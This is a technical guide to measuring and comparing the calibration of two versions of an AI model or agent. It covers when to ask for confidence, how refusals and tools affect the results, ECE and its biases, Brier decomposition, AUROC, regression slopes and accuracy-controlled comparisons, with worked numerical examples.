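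Evaluators should ask for confidence at the point where the decision under study is made, which is before the run for accepting a task and after it for submitting the result. For decisions during the run, such as whether to stop and ask for help, they must also choose how to define the same point in two runs of different lengths. One way is to use a percentage of the run. If the old version takes 60 steps and the new one takes 20, the halfway point is step 30 for the old version and step 10 for the new. This compares the versions at the same stage, but an operator can't use percentages live because the total is unknown until the run ends, whereas fixed step numbers do work live. With either method, both agents need the same step limit and should be told what it is, because their chance of success depends on it.

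Long conversations may also shift confidence, although the evidence is weak. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models just 15 questions each, followed each question with four neutral requests for elaboration, and compared confidence at turn 1 and turn 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 points, GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. Almost all the change came from the five open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6.

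The calibration errors in the same experiment are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's error rose from 0.355 at turn 1 to 0.629 at turn 5, but it was 0.196, 0.484 and 0.059 in between. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the same questions five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first conversation. A model carries nothing over between separate conversations, so noisy scoring of the open-ended answers is a more likely explanation than better calibration. The control is still worth copying because it shows how much the numbers vary without any influence from earlier turns.

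### Search tools and code tools

Tools can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on what they do. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool. The study measured the model's average confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

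Confidence in these wrong answers rose with web search. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was 0.879 without search, 0.901 with prompted search and 0.948 after training. Confidence fell with a code interpreter, which runs the programs the model writes. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it was 0.968 without code, 0.915 with prompted code and 0.868 after training. Confidence moved in the same directions on the other factual benchmark and the other two mathematics sets. Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy search results and the fall to the definite feedback from running code.

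The design does not rule out other explanations. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the type of question changed along with the tool. Prompted code use also cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, and failed programs may have lowered confidence.

Confidence in wrong answers does not measure calibration, because it can rise while overall overconfidence falls. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% after search training. If confidence without tools was about 0.88 on all questions, average confidence would exceed accuracy by about 72 points. After training, the gap would be only 57 points even if the agent had reported a confidence of 1 every time. Overall overconfidence therefore probably shrank, although the agent became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. An evaluator who gives only the newer version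 access to search could see both effects and mistake them for effects of the new model.

### Confidence in isolation and behaviour in the loop

Asking about each task in isolation is easy, but the answers may be poor predictors of what the agent will do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) collected confidence from seven models on isolated questions, then tested how the same models acted when they bet on forecasting questions at market odds, answered trivia with an optional search tool, or faced a user who told them their answer was wrong.

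The models' actions often contradicted their confidence. In the betting task, no model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its confidence favoured, although most had bet correctly on a simple coin toss. With the search tool, models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some there was almost no relationship. Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the experiments. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from seven models, but it doesn't support using calibration on isolated questions as a substitute for watching the agent act.

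Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, could predict nearly all of the decisions made by the models they tested from the models' stated confidence. Those models gave an estimate for the same contract they were deciding on, which may explain the closer match, although the tasks and models also differed. An evaluator who wants to explain an agent's decisions should therefore collect confidence inside the agent loop, with the same instructions, tools and history the agent has when it decides.

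Asking a model for its confidence can change its behaviour. Pal and colleagues found that when they asked open models to add a percentage to their answers, the models' willingness to defend an answer followed their confidence more closely. The improvement was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.01 when they used token probabilities. To check for this, the evaluator can run some of the tasks without the confidence question and see whether acceptance and success rates change.

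### Refusals and unreadable answers

Sometimes a version refuses to answer, or the scoring program can't read its answer or confidence. Michael and colleagues left out every response they could not read. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure calibration only on the answers a model gave, because they already count refusals in a separate score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals as wrong so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping difficult items.

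Leaving refusals out can make a version that refuses hard questions look better calibrated. Suppose the old version answers 100 four-option questions. On 60 easy ones it reports a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right, and on 40 hard ones it reports 0.8 and gets only 12 right. The new version does the same on the easy questions but refuses 30 of the hard ones. It answers the other 10 with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 3 right.

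| Scoring | Old version: ECE | New version: ECE | Old version: Brier score | New version: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out refusals | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Only questions both answered | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Refusal = random answer at 25% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 0.156 |

The two versions are equally calibrated on the 70 questions that both answered, assuming the old version did equally well on the hard questions the new version answered and the ones it refused. The new version appears much better calibrated when the evaluator leaves out refusals, but it is exactly as overconfident as before when it attempts a hard question.

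The last row uses the rule from ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al.), which replaces a refusal or unreadable response with a randomly chosen answer and a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options. Each refusal then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. This penalizes the new version for refusing, but less than for a confident error. The rule suits the Brier score better than the ECE, because a random answer at 25% is perfectly calibrated on average and so lowers the new version's ECE even further.

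Agent tasks rarely have such a chance level. A random program will almost never fix a bug, so the equivalent rule would score each refusal as a failure with a confidence of 0. A version could then get a Brier score of 0, the best possible, by refusing every task. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes a similar problem with the logarithmic score, under which an abstention with a confidence of 0 does as well as the best-scored wrong answer. It is better to treat an agent's refusal as a declined task that gets no credit, and for the evaluator to have the agent attempt a sample of declined tasks where possible.

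Responses with unreadable confidence should be counted separately, since they may reflect a formatting fault rather than caution. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* scores an unreadable confidence as 0, which affected up to 5.9% of questions for one method. If the answer is correct, a confidence of 0 gives it the worst possible Brier score, so a missing confidence tag looks like extreme underconfidence. Allowing both versions the same number of retries removes many of these cases.

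Refusal rates also depend on the format of the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on 34.5% of true/false questions but on at most 7.4% of four-option questions under the same change to the prompt. A rise in refusals from one version to the next is therefore evidence of greater caution only if the format stayed the same. Even then, the evaluator should read a sample of the refusals, because some may be unrelated to how likely the model was to be right. Most of the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded on questions about the wording of well-known books were models declining to reproduce copyrighted text.

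## Which measures describe a difference in calibration?

Every measure in this section needs only a confidence and an outcome for each decision. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

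We can test the measures on versions A and B from the earlier example. Both report a confidence of 0.9 on 500 offers and 0.3 on another 500. A succeeds on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, while B succeeds on 70% and 50%.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the decisions into bins by confidence and takes

ECE = the sum over bins of (n_k / n) × |ȳ_k − c̄_k|,

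where n_k is the number of decisions in bin k, n is the total, ȳ_k is the share that succeeded and c̄_k is the mean confidence. Version A has an ECE of 0. Version B's is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, which means that its confidence is 20 points away from its success rate on average.

That result depends on the bins. If the evaluator put all of B's decisions into one bin, the ECE would shrink to the overall confidence gap, which is 0. Wide bins let errors of opposite sign cancel, while narrow bins contain few decisions each. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that an analyst who is free to choose the bins can fudge the result, on purpose or by accident. Lin and colleagues add that the choice can change which of two methods ranks higher. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the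 bin width to the ECE, so that nobody gains by widening the bins.

ECE can change depending on which bin includes a value that falls on an edge, and language models make this problem worse because they report a few round numbers repeatedly. Suppose a version reports 0.90 on half of its decisions and succeeds on 95% of them, and reports 0.95 on the other half and succeeds on 90%. If the top bin starts just above 0.90, the two values fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.05. If the top bin includes 0.90, they share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.925, and the ECE is 0.

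Bins with equal numbers of decisions don't solve this. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions, so with ten equal bins, six would contain only 100s, and the software would have to divide identical reports among them arbitrarily. If a version uses only a few values, giving each common value its own bin and merging the rare ones by a rule fixed in advance is cleaner. Both versions should get the same bins.

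### Why small samples make ECE too high

Take a perfectly calibrated version and a bin with 20 decisions, each with a confidence and a true success probability of 0.5. The expected number of successes is 10, but the actual number will often be 8 or 13. ECE counts a shortfall and an excess alike as error, so they can't cancel. The expected gap in the bin is

E|X/20 − 0.5| ≈ 0.09,

where X is the number of successes. Averaging over many such bins doesn't help, because every bin contributes a positive amount. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so with 200 in the bin it is still about 0.03.

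In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) show the effect with realistic confidences. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of an image classifier, measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. With 200 decisions per run, the measured ECE was systematically large, although the true calibration error was zero.

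Subtracting one version's ECE from another's does not remove the bias. Roelofs and colleagues found it most severe for perfectly calibrated models. Suppose the first version is perfectly calibrated and the second reports 0.3 confidence on 20 tasks that it solves half the time, so its true error is 0.20. The second version's expected measured gap is 0.203, a bias of only 0.003, because its observed success rate rarely falls below 0.3. The true difference between the versions is 0.20, but the expected difference in the measured values is only about 0.11. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also notes that the amount of overestimation can vary between models.

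Unequal sample sizes can also create a difference from nothing. If an older version accepted 200 tasks in a bin and its successor accepted 20, and both were perfectly calibrated at 0.5, their expected gaps would be 0.03 and 0.09. Evaluators should therefore compare ECEs only on equal numbers of decisions, and preferably with a corrected estimate. Roelofs and colleagues recommend two:

- The debiased estimator works out the bias in each bin and subtracts it. It did better for perfectly calibrated models.
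- The sweep estimator uses bins with equal numbers of decisions, and as many of them as possible while accuracy still never falls from one bin to the next. It did better for miscalibrated models.

The sweep estimator assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy. This is reasonable for the image classifiers it was tested on, but may not hold for the confidence a language model states. *V-ECE* (2026) instead measures how much a correction learned on some of the data improves predictions on the rest. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so it is more likely to miss miscalibration than to report it where there is none.

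### Smoothing instead of binning

ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes. A version that solves half of its tasks and reports 0.5 confidence on all of them has an ECE of 0. If it instead reports 0.501 on every task it solves and 0.499 on every task it fails, its ECE with ten equal bins is 0.499, because a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups. With five bins, both groups fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and the ECE is still 0. The problem remains without bins. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to perfect calibration and still have an ECE of almost 0.5.

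Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving weighted average. At each point t on the confidence scale, they average the errors Y − c of all decisions, giving most weight to those with confidence near t, and then add up the absolute values along the scale:

smoothed ECE = ∫ |average of K(t, c) × (Y − c)| dt.

K is a bell-shaped weight whose width, the bandwidth, determines how far the averaging reaches. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the version that reports 0.501 and 0.499 has a smoothed ECE of about 0.008. Version B has a smoothed ECE of 0.20, the same as its ordinary ECE, because 0.3 and 0.9 are too far apart to be averaged together. On one sample dataset, Błasiok and Nakkiran obtained an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a smoothed ECE of 0.138 ± 0.016.

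Their method chooses the bandwidth automatically, in proportion to the error it finds. This is convenient for a single model but a problem when comparing versions, because the worse-calibrated version gets more smoothing, which lowers its score. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which applies the measure to language models, fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 to keep results comparable with binned ECE. Fixing it for both versions is better here too. The report should also name the software, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another measure called smooth ECE and a third called smooth calibration error.

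It is less clear how much smoothing matters in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram et al. (2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked their own smoothed version on image classifiers, and suggest that its theoretical faults may be avoidable. But image classifiers produce finely graded confidences. There is less reason to expect the two measures to agree when stated confidences fall on a few round numbers, often at the edge of a bin.

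### Cumulative calibration errors

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and bandwidths. The evaluator sorts the decisions from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of the errors:

C_k = (1/n) × the sum of (Y_j − c_j) over the first k decisions, with C_0 = 0.

The total, C_k, rises where the version is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. Two summaries of C_k are the maximum deviation, which is its largest absolute value, and the range, which is its highest value minus its lowest. The range equals the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of the confidence scale.

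Version B's total rises to 500 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.10 over the decisions at 0.3, then falls back to 0 over those at 0.9, so its maximum deviation and range are both 0.10. Version A's total stays near 0.

Chance alone moves the path too, but Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give its expected size in large samples. For a perfectly calibrated version, the range averages about 1.60 × σ and the maximum deviation about 1.25 × σ, where

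σ = √(the sum of c_j × (1 − c_j)) / n.

With the confidences of versions A and B, σ is 0.012, so a calibrated version would show a range of about 0.02 by chance. B's range is five times that. The range expected by chance shrinks towards 0 as the number of decisions grows. But a calibrated version's ECE stops falling at a level called the noise floor if the evaluator uses the extra data to make the bins narrower, with about as many decisions in each as before.

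A running total understates errors that alternate in direction along the confidence scale, because they partly cancel. Suppose a version reports 0.2 on a quarter of its decisions, 0.5 on half and 0.8 on a quarter, and succeeds on 30%, 40% and 90% of them. Every group is off by 10 points, so its ECE is 0.10. Its running total goes to +0.025, then −0.025, then 0, for a maximum deviation of 0.025 and a range of 0.05. The range is the better measure because it captures the full error of the overconfident middle group. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues order equal confidences at random, so the result varies slightly from run to run when thousands of decisions share a value. Reading the total only at the end of each group of ties removes that variation.

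### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × the sum of (c_i − Y_i)².

Version A scores 0.15 and version B 0.27. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probability of each outcome. A version can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or moving its forecasts toward the average.

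Calibration is only part of what the score measures. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to split it, due to Murphy (1973):

Brier = the sum of (n_k / n)(c̄_k − ȳ_k)² − the sum of (n_k / n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

where ȳ is the overall accuracy. The first term is the calibration error, squared within each bin. The second is resolution, or how far success rates in the bins spread around the overall accuracy, and it lowers the score. The third is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on accuracy. The split is exact when all the decisions in a bin have the same confidence.

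The table adds two more versions with the same 60% accuracy. The constant version reports a confidence of 0.60 on every task. The hedging version reports 0.8 on every task it goes on to solve and 0.2 on every task it fails.

| Version | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
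| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Hedging | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A's Brier score is 0.12 better than B's, but only 0.04 of that comes from calibration. The other 0.08 comes from resolution. Someone who saw only the total scores and attributed the whole difference to calibration would overstate the difference in calibration threefold.

The hedging version shows that a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration. It scores 0.11 lower than version A, although its confidence is 20 points off on every decision and version A's is never off. Its much higher resolution more than offsets its calibration error. It is the more useful version for most purposes, and recalibration would fix its one fault.

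*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains why calibration contributes so little to the Brier score. An error of ε in a stated probability raises the expected score by ε², so an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01. If the true probability of an outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecast matches it exactly, the expected score rises by 0.07. Differences in task difficulty can therefore easily outweigh differences in forecast quality. In Hoessly's simulations with 1,000 cases, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 in one clinical setting, while forecasts that were 10 points too high had a median of 0.064 in another setting where outcomes were easier to predict. Brier scores are comparable only when both model versions are tested on the same tasks, and even then the outcome variance changes with accuracy (see the next section).

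### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Draw one success and one failure at random and bet that the success has the higher confidence; as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it, AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties,

AUROC = P(c of the success > c of the failure) + ½ P(the two are equal).

Version A gave a confidence of 0.9 to 75% of its 600 successes and 0.3 to 87.5% of its 400 failures. If every success is paired with every failure, the success has the higher confidence in 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6% of pairs and the two are tied in 31.3%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.656 + 0.156 = 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.60 for version B.

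Many papers, including Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's, print the formula without the second term. Omitting it makes no difference for finely graded confidences, but here it would change 0.81 and 0.60 to 0.66 and 0.36, and B would appear to rank its successes below its failures. For models that give a confidence of 95 or 100 most of the time, the report should state how the software treats ties.

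AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can't detect miscalibration. It can also be high for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. Lin and colleagues warn that output length can drive it, and agents' runs vary widely in length. If long runs usually fail, and a confidence score built from token probabilities falls as text accumulates, the AUROC will be high even if the score reflects only length. An evaluator can check for this by computing the AUROC of run length alone.

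### Intercept and slope

A logistic regression of outcome on confidence supplies the direction of the calibration error, which ECE leaves out. Write the log-odds of a probability p as logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and fit

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(c).

If the version is calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means its confidences are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

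For version B, confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 have log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85, and its success rates of 70% and 50% have log-odds of 0.85 and 0. The slope is therefore (0.85 − 0) / (2.20 + 0.85) ≈ 0.28, and the intercept is about 0.24. A slope this far below 1 means that B's confidences are too extreme. The intercept is the log-odds of success at a confidence of 0.5, and here it corresponds to a success rate of 56%.

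Some evaluators fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which then measures whether confidence is too low or too high overall. For B, this intercept is exactly 0 because B's mean confidence equals its accuracy. Like the confidence gap, which Hoessly calls calibration in the large, it misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out on average. A report should state which intercept it gives.

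The regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, so it misses errors that bend around that line. The version that reported 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and succeeded on 30%, 40% and 90% gets an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the values for perfect calibration. The method also fails at the ends of the scale, where language models' confidences often fall. A confidence of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to replace it with a smaller value, and the choice of value changes the slope. Suppose a version reports 1 on half of its decisions and succeeds on 90% of those, and reports 0.5 on the rest and succeeds on 50%. Replacing 1 with 0.99 gives a slope of 0.48, and replacing it with 0.999 gives 0.32. The evaluator has to use the same replacement value for both versions, and if they report 1 at very different rates, it is better to leave the slope out.

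### What a low ECE can hide

The constant version in the table has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. Real models rarely give the same confidence on every question, but recent evidence shows that some come close.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested open models from five developers on science and mathematics questions. Many models tuned to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one answer option, whether or not it was right. When asked to state their confidence, the models also kept to a few high scores, and in the instruction-tuned models these scores had no visible relation to accuracy.

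When confidence is nearly constant, ECE mostly measures accuracy. A model that always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.55 on a test where it is right 40% of the time, 0.15 where it is right 80% of the time and 0 where it is right 95% of the time. In all three cases, its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE did detect the damage from instruction tuning in the data of Müller and colleagues, where it got worse in most model families. It is most likely to mislead on tests where a model gets most answers right, and newer versions do so on more tests. Müller and colleagues therefore show a calibration plot with every ECE.

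Pooling can mislead in another way when the model is an agent. Lin and colleagues collected confidence at several points during runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. A single calibration error over all points hid overconfidence late in the runs, which appeared only when they computed the error for each stage. They also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Researchers who compare versions using confidence collected during runs should therefore report each measure by stage.

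### A set to report together

Four measures cover the ways in which two versions can differ, and each answers its own question.

| Question | Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good are the confidences overall, and which part changed? | Brier score with its three terms | 0.15 (0 − 0.09 + 0.24) | 0.27 (0.04 − 0.01 + 0.24) |
| How far is confidence from the success rate? | ECE, debiased, with the same bins for both | 0 | 0.20 |
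| Do successes get higher confidence than failures? | AUROC, with ties counted as half | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Is confidence too high, too low or too extreme? | Intercept and slope | 0 and 1 | 0.24 and 0.28 |

When stated confidences fall on a few round numbers, ECE with one bin per common value is the easiest measure to explain. For token probabilities, which are finely graded, the cumulative range is a better choice for the second row because the evaluator has nothing to tune. Smoothed ECE with a fixed bandwidth is a reasonable alternative if readers want a number close to the familiar ECE.

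Each version also needs a reliability diagram, which plots the success rate in each bin against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, points below it are overconfident and points above it are underconfident. Version B would have one point below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.7), and one above, at (0.3, 0.5). The diagram is the only item in the set that shows where on the confidence scale the errors lie, which matters most near an operator's acceptance threshold. It should also show how many decisions each point represents, since a gap of 20 percentage points may rest on only five decisions. Błasiok and Nakkiran show this by varying the thickness of the curve. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that a comparison should also show sharpness, because two methods can have similar curves but differ in how much their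 confidences distinguish between cases.

The measures sometimes differ on which version is better. If ECE and AUROC both fall from one version to the next, the newer version has probably moved its confidences towards its average accuracy. Its confidences then match its accuracy more closely but separate successes from failures less well, so an operator who uses them to choose tasks may earn less. If ECE, AUROC and resolution all rise, recalibrating the newer version on a few hundred past decisions may correct its calibration while keeping the improved separation. Publishing the confidence and outcome of every decision lets readers with a different threshold or cost of failure work out which case applies to them.

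## Is the newer version better calibrated, or only more often right?

Suppose an older and a newer version both report a confidence of 0.9 on every task, but the older one succeeds on 60% of the tasks and the newer one on 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, entirely because the newer version succeeds more often.

Whether that counts as better calibration depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A user who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of success is now wrong by 10 points instead of 30, so the newer version is better calibrated by the usual definition. A developer may instead want to know whether the model has become better at reporting its confidence. It has not, because it still gives the same number for every task.

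The difference between being better calibrated and being right more often matters once the tasks get harder. If the newer version then succeeds 60% of the time but still reports 0.9 confidence, the user can no longer rely on its reported confidence.

### How accuracy moves the calibration error

Real versions vary their confidence, but accuracy affects their scores in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* considers two models with the same distribution of confidence when they are right, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution when they are wrong, with mean μ₀. They differ only in their accuracy a. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

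ECE = μ₀ − a × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

If a model's mean confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.26 at 60% accuracy and 0.08 at 80%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.9 percentage points.

Higher accuracy can also raise the ECE if it leaves the model underconfident. A version that always reports 0.6 confidence has an ECE of 0 if it succeeds 60% of the time. If its successor still reports 0.6 but succeeds 80% of the time, the ECE rises to 0.20. An evaluator who looked only at the ECE would conclude that the developer had damaged the model's calibration.

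The paper looked for this pattern in eight pairs of open models on five question sets. The larger the accuracy gap between the two models, the larger the ECE gap tended to be in favour of the more accurate one (correlation −0.67, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the advantage is mechanical, because more capable models might also be better at judging their own answers, which would produce the same correlation.

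### Three ways to control for accuracy

To separate the two explanations, the paper proposes accuracy-controlled evaluation, or ACE, which compares two models in three ways. Suppose the two versions from the start of this section attempt the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Newer version succeeds | Newer version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Older version succeeds | 55 | 5 |
| Older version fails | 25 | 15 |

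The instance-aligned view keeps only the tasks on which both versions had the same outcome. Here that leaves 55 shared successes and 15 shared failures, so both versions have an accuracy of 55/70, or 78.6%. Both report 0.9 confidence, so both have an ECE of 0.11, and the apparent improvement disappears. The evaluator can also compare the two versions' confidence on the shared failures alone.

The distribution-aligned view keeps all the tasks but changes how much each one counts, so that the more accurate version's successes and failures match the other's accuracy. To bring a version from accuracy a down to a target accuracy a′, the evaluator gives

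- each success the weight a′ / a,
- each failure the weight (1 − a′) / (1 − a).

The newer version's 80 successes each get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, for a total of 60, and its 20 failures each get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, for a total of 40. Its weighted accuracy is then 60% and its ECE is 0.30, the same as the older version's.

In the candidate-aligned view, the evaluator pools both versions' answers to a question and has each version rate its confidence that each answer is correct. Since both versions judge the same answers, neither can gain from having produced more correct ones. This view also shows whether a version favours its own answers. However, it requires extra runs, and it measures how well a version judges given answers, which is a different skill from estimating its own chance of success before it starts.

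### How often the ranking reversed

The eight pairs compare model sizes or reasoning modes, not a release with its successor. Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five each compare one model in two reasoning modes: Qwen3 at three sizes, with thinking on or off, and GPT-OSS at two sizes, with high or low effort. The question sets are FreshQA and TriviaQA (factual questions), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects) and the reasoning part of LiveBench. The paper measured confidence as a stated number, as P(True) and as agreement between ten samples.

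A ranking reverses when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after controlling for accuracy. In the size comparisons, between 0% and 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the view, the measure and the source of confidence. In the reasoning-mode comparisons, the rate reached 60% for stated confidence in the distribution-aligned view and 65% for sample agreement in the candidate-aligned view.

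Many of these reversals are uncertain. Of the 720 comparisons across all combinations, 265 reversed, but only 122 of those remained reversals in at least 95% of 2,000 resamplings of the questions. If a case counts as reversed when any one of the three views disagrees with the raw ECE, 86 of 120 cases are reversed. If both the raw and the controlled difference must also be clearly distinguishable from zero, the count drops to 31, about a quarter of the cases.

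Reversals were generally much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points. Above that, they did not keep becoming more common as the gap grew. Reversals are therefore less likely after a small update that raises accuracy by 2 or 3 points than after a new generation that raises it by 20.

The two Qwen2.5 models, answering 1,500 TriviaQA questions and stating their confidence, show what a reversal looks like.

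| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| ECE, all questions | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| ECE, questions with the same outcome | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| ECE, reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 32.8% | 40.0% |
| ECE, shared pool of answers | 28.4% | 18.6% |

The larger model leads the smaller one by 12 points on the raw score. The two are tied on the 1,003 questions where both had the same outcome, and the larger model is 7 points behind after reweighting. But when both models judge the same pool of answers, the larger one leads by 10 points.

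The same thing can happen when tasks allow partial credit, as programming tasks often do. On 500 problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises, the two models estimated what share of the tests their programs would pass. The 72B model passed 53.2% of the tests on average, and the 7B model passed 31.7%. The 72B model's raw ECE was 8.0 points lower than the 7B model's, but it was 5.9 points higher on problems where both had the same score and 8.5 points higher after reweighting.

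### When a calibrated version fails the test

Reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated version look miscalibrated. Suppose the newer version always reports 0.8 and succeeds on 80% of its tasks, while the older one always reports 0.6 and succeeds on 60%. Both have an ECE of 0. If the evaluator reweights the newer version's results to an accuracy of 60%, it still reports 0.8, so its ECE rises to 0.20. The newer version then ranks well below the older one in the distribution-aligned view.

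The error comes from selecting tasks by their outcomes. The version reported 0.8 confidence before anyone knew which tasks would succeed, and that figure was right for the tasks it faced. The evaluator then used the outcomes to build a different mix of tasks, with twice as many failures, and compared the 0.8 with the success rate in that mix.

There is a way to repair this. ACE does not include it; the calculation is made here. Write the odds of a probability p as p/(1 − p). Among decisions with a calibrated confidence of p, a share p succeed and a share 1 − p fail. After weighting, the odds of success at that confidence are

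p/(1 − p) × k, where k = [a′/(1 − a′)] / [a/(1 − a)].

The multiplier k is the same at every level of confidence, so the evaluator can multiply the odds of each stated confidence by k before computing the ECE. In the example, 80% accuracy has odds of 4 and 60% has odds of 1.5, so k = 1.5/4 = 0.375. A stated confidence of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. This equals the weighted accuracy, so the calibration error is zero.

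The correction works as well when confidence varies. Version A's calibrated successor from the earlier example reported 0.9 on 800 offers and 0.3 on 200, and its accuracy was 78%. When its results are reweighted to match version A's accuracy of 60%, it is right on 79% of the offers at 0.9 and 15% of those at 0.3, so its ECE is 0.12. Rescaling its odds changes 0.9 to 0.79 and 0.3 to 0.15, which brings the ECE back to 0.

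Keeping only tasks where both versions had the same outcome also selects on outcomes, and can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the two calibrated versions, reporting 0.6 and 0.8, have the results in the 100-task table above. On the 70 tasks where their outcomes match, both succeed 78.6% of the time. The older version seems underconfident by 19 points, while the newer one is off by 1. The next table gives the ECE of the older and newer versions under each method.

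| Method | Both always report 0.9: older, newer | Calibrated at 0.6 and 0.8: older, newer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| Tasks with the same outcome | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.01 |
| Reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0.20 |
| Reweighted, with odds rescaled | 0.30, 0.17 | 0, 0 |

The last row shows a drawback of rescaling the odds. Two versions that report 0.9 on everything assign confidence in the same way, and plain reweighting correctly gives them the same score. Rescaling makes the newer version look better again, because it lowers that version's 0.9 to 0.77, as if its reported confidence would fall with its success rate.

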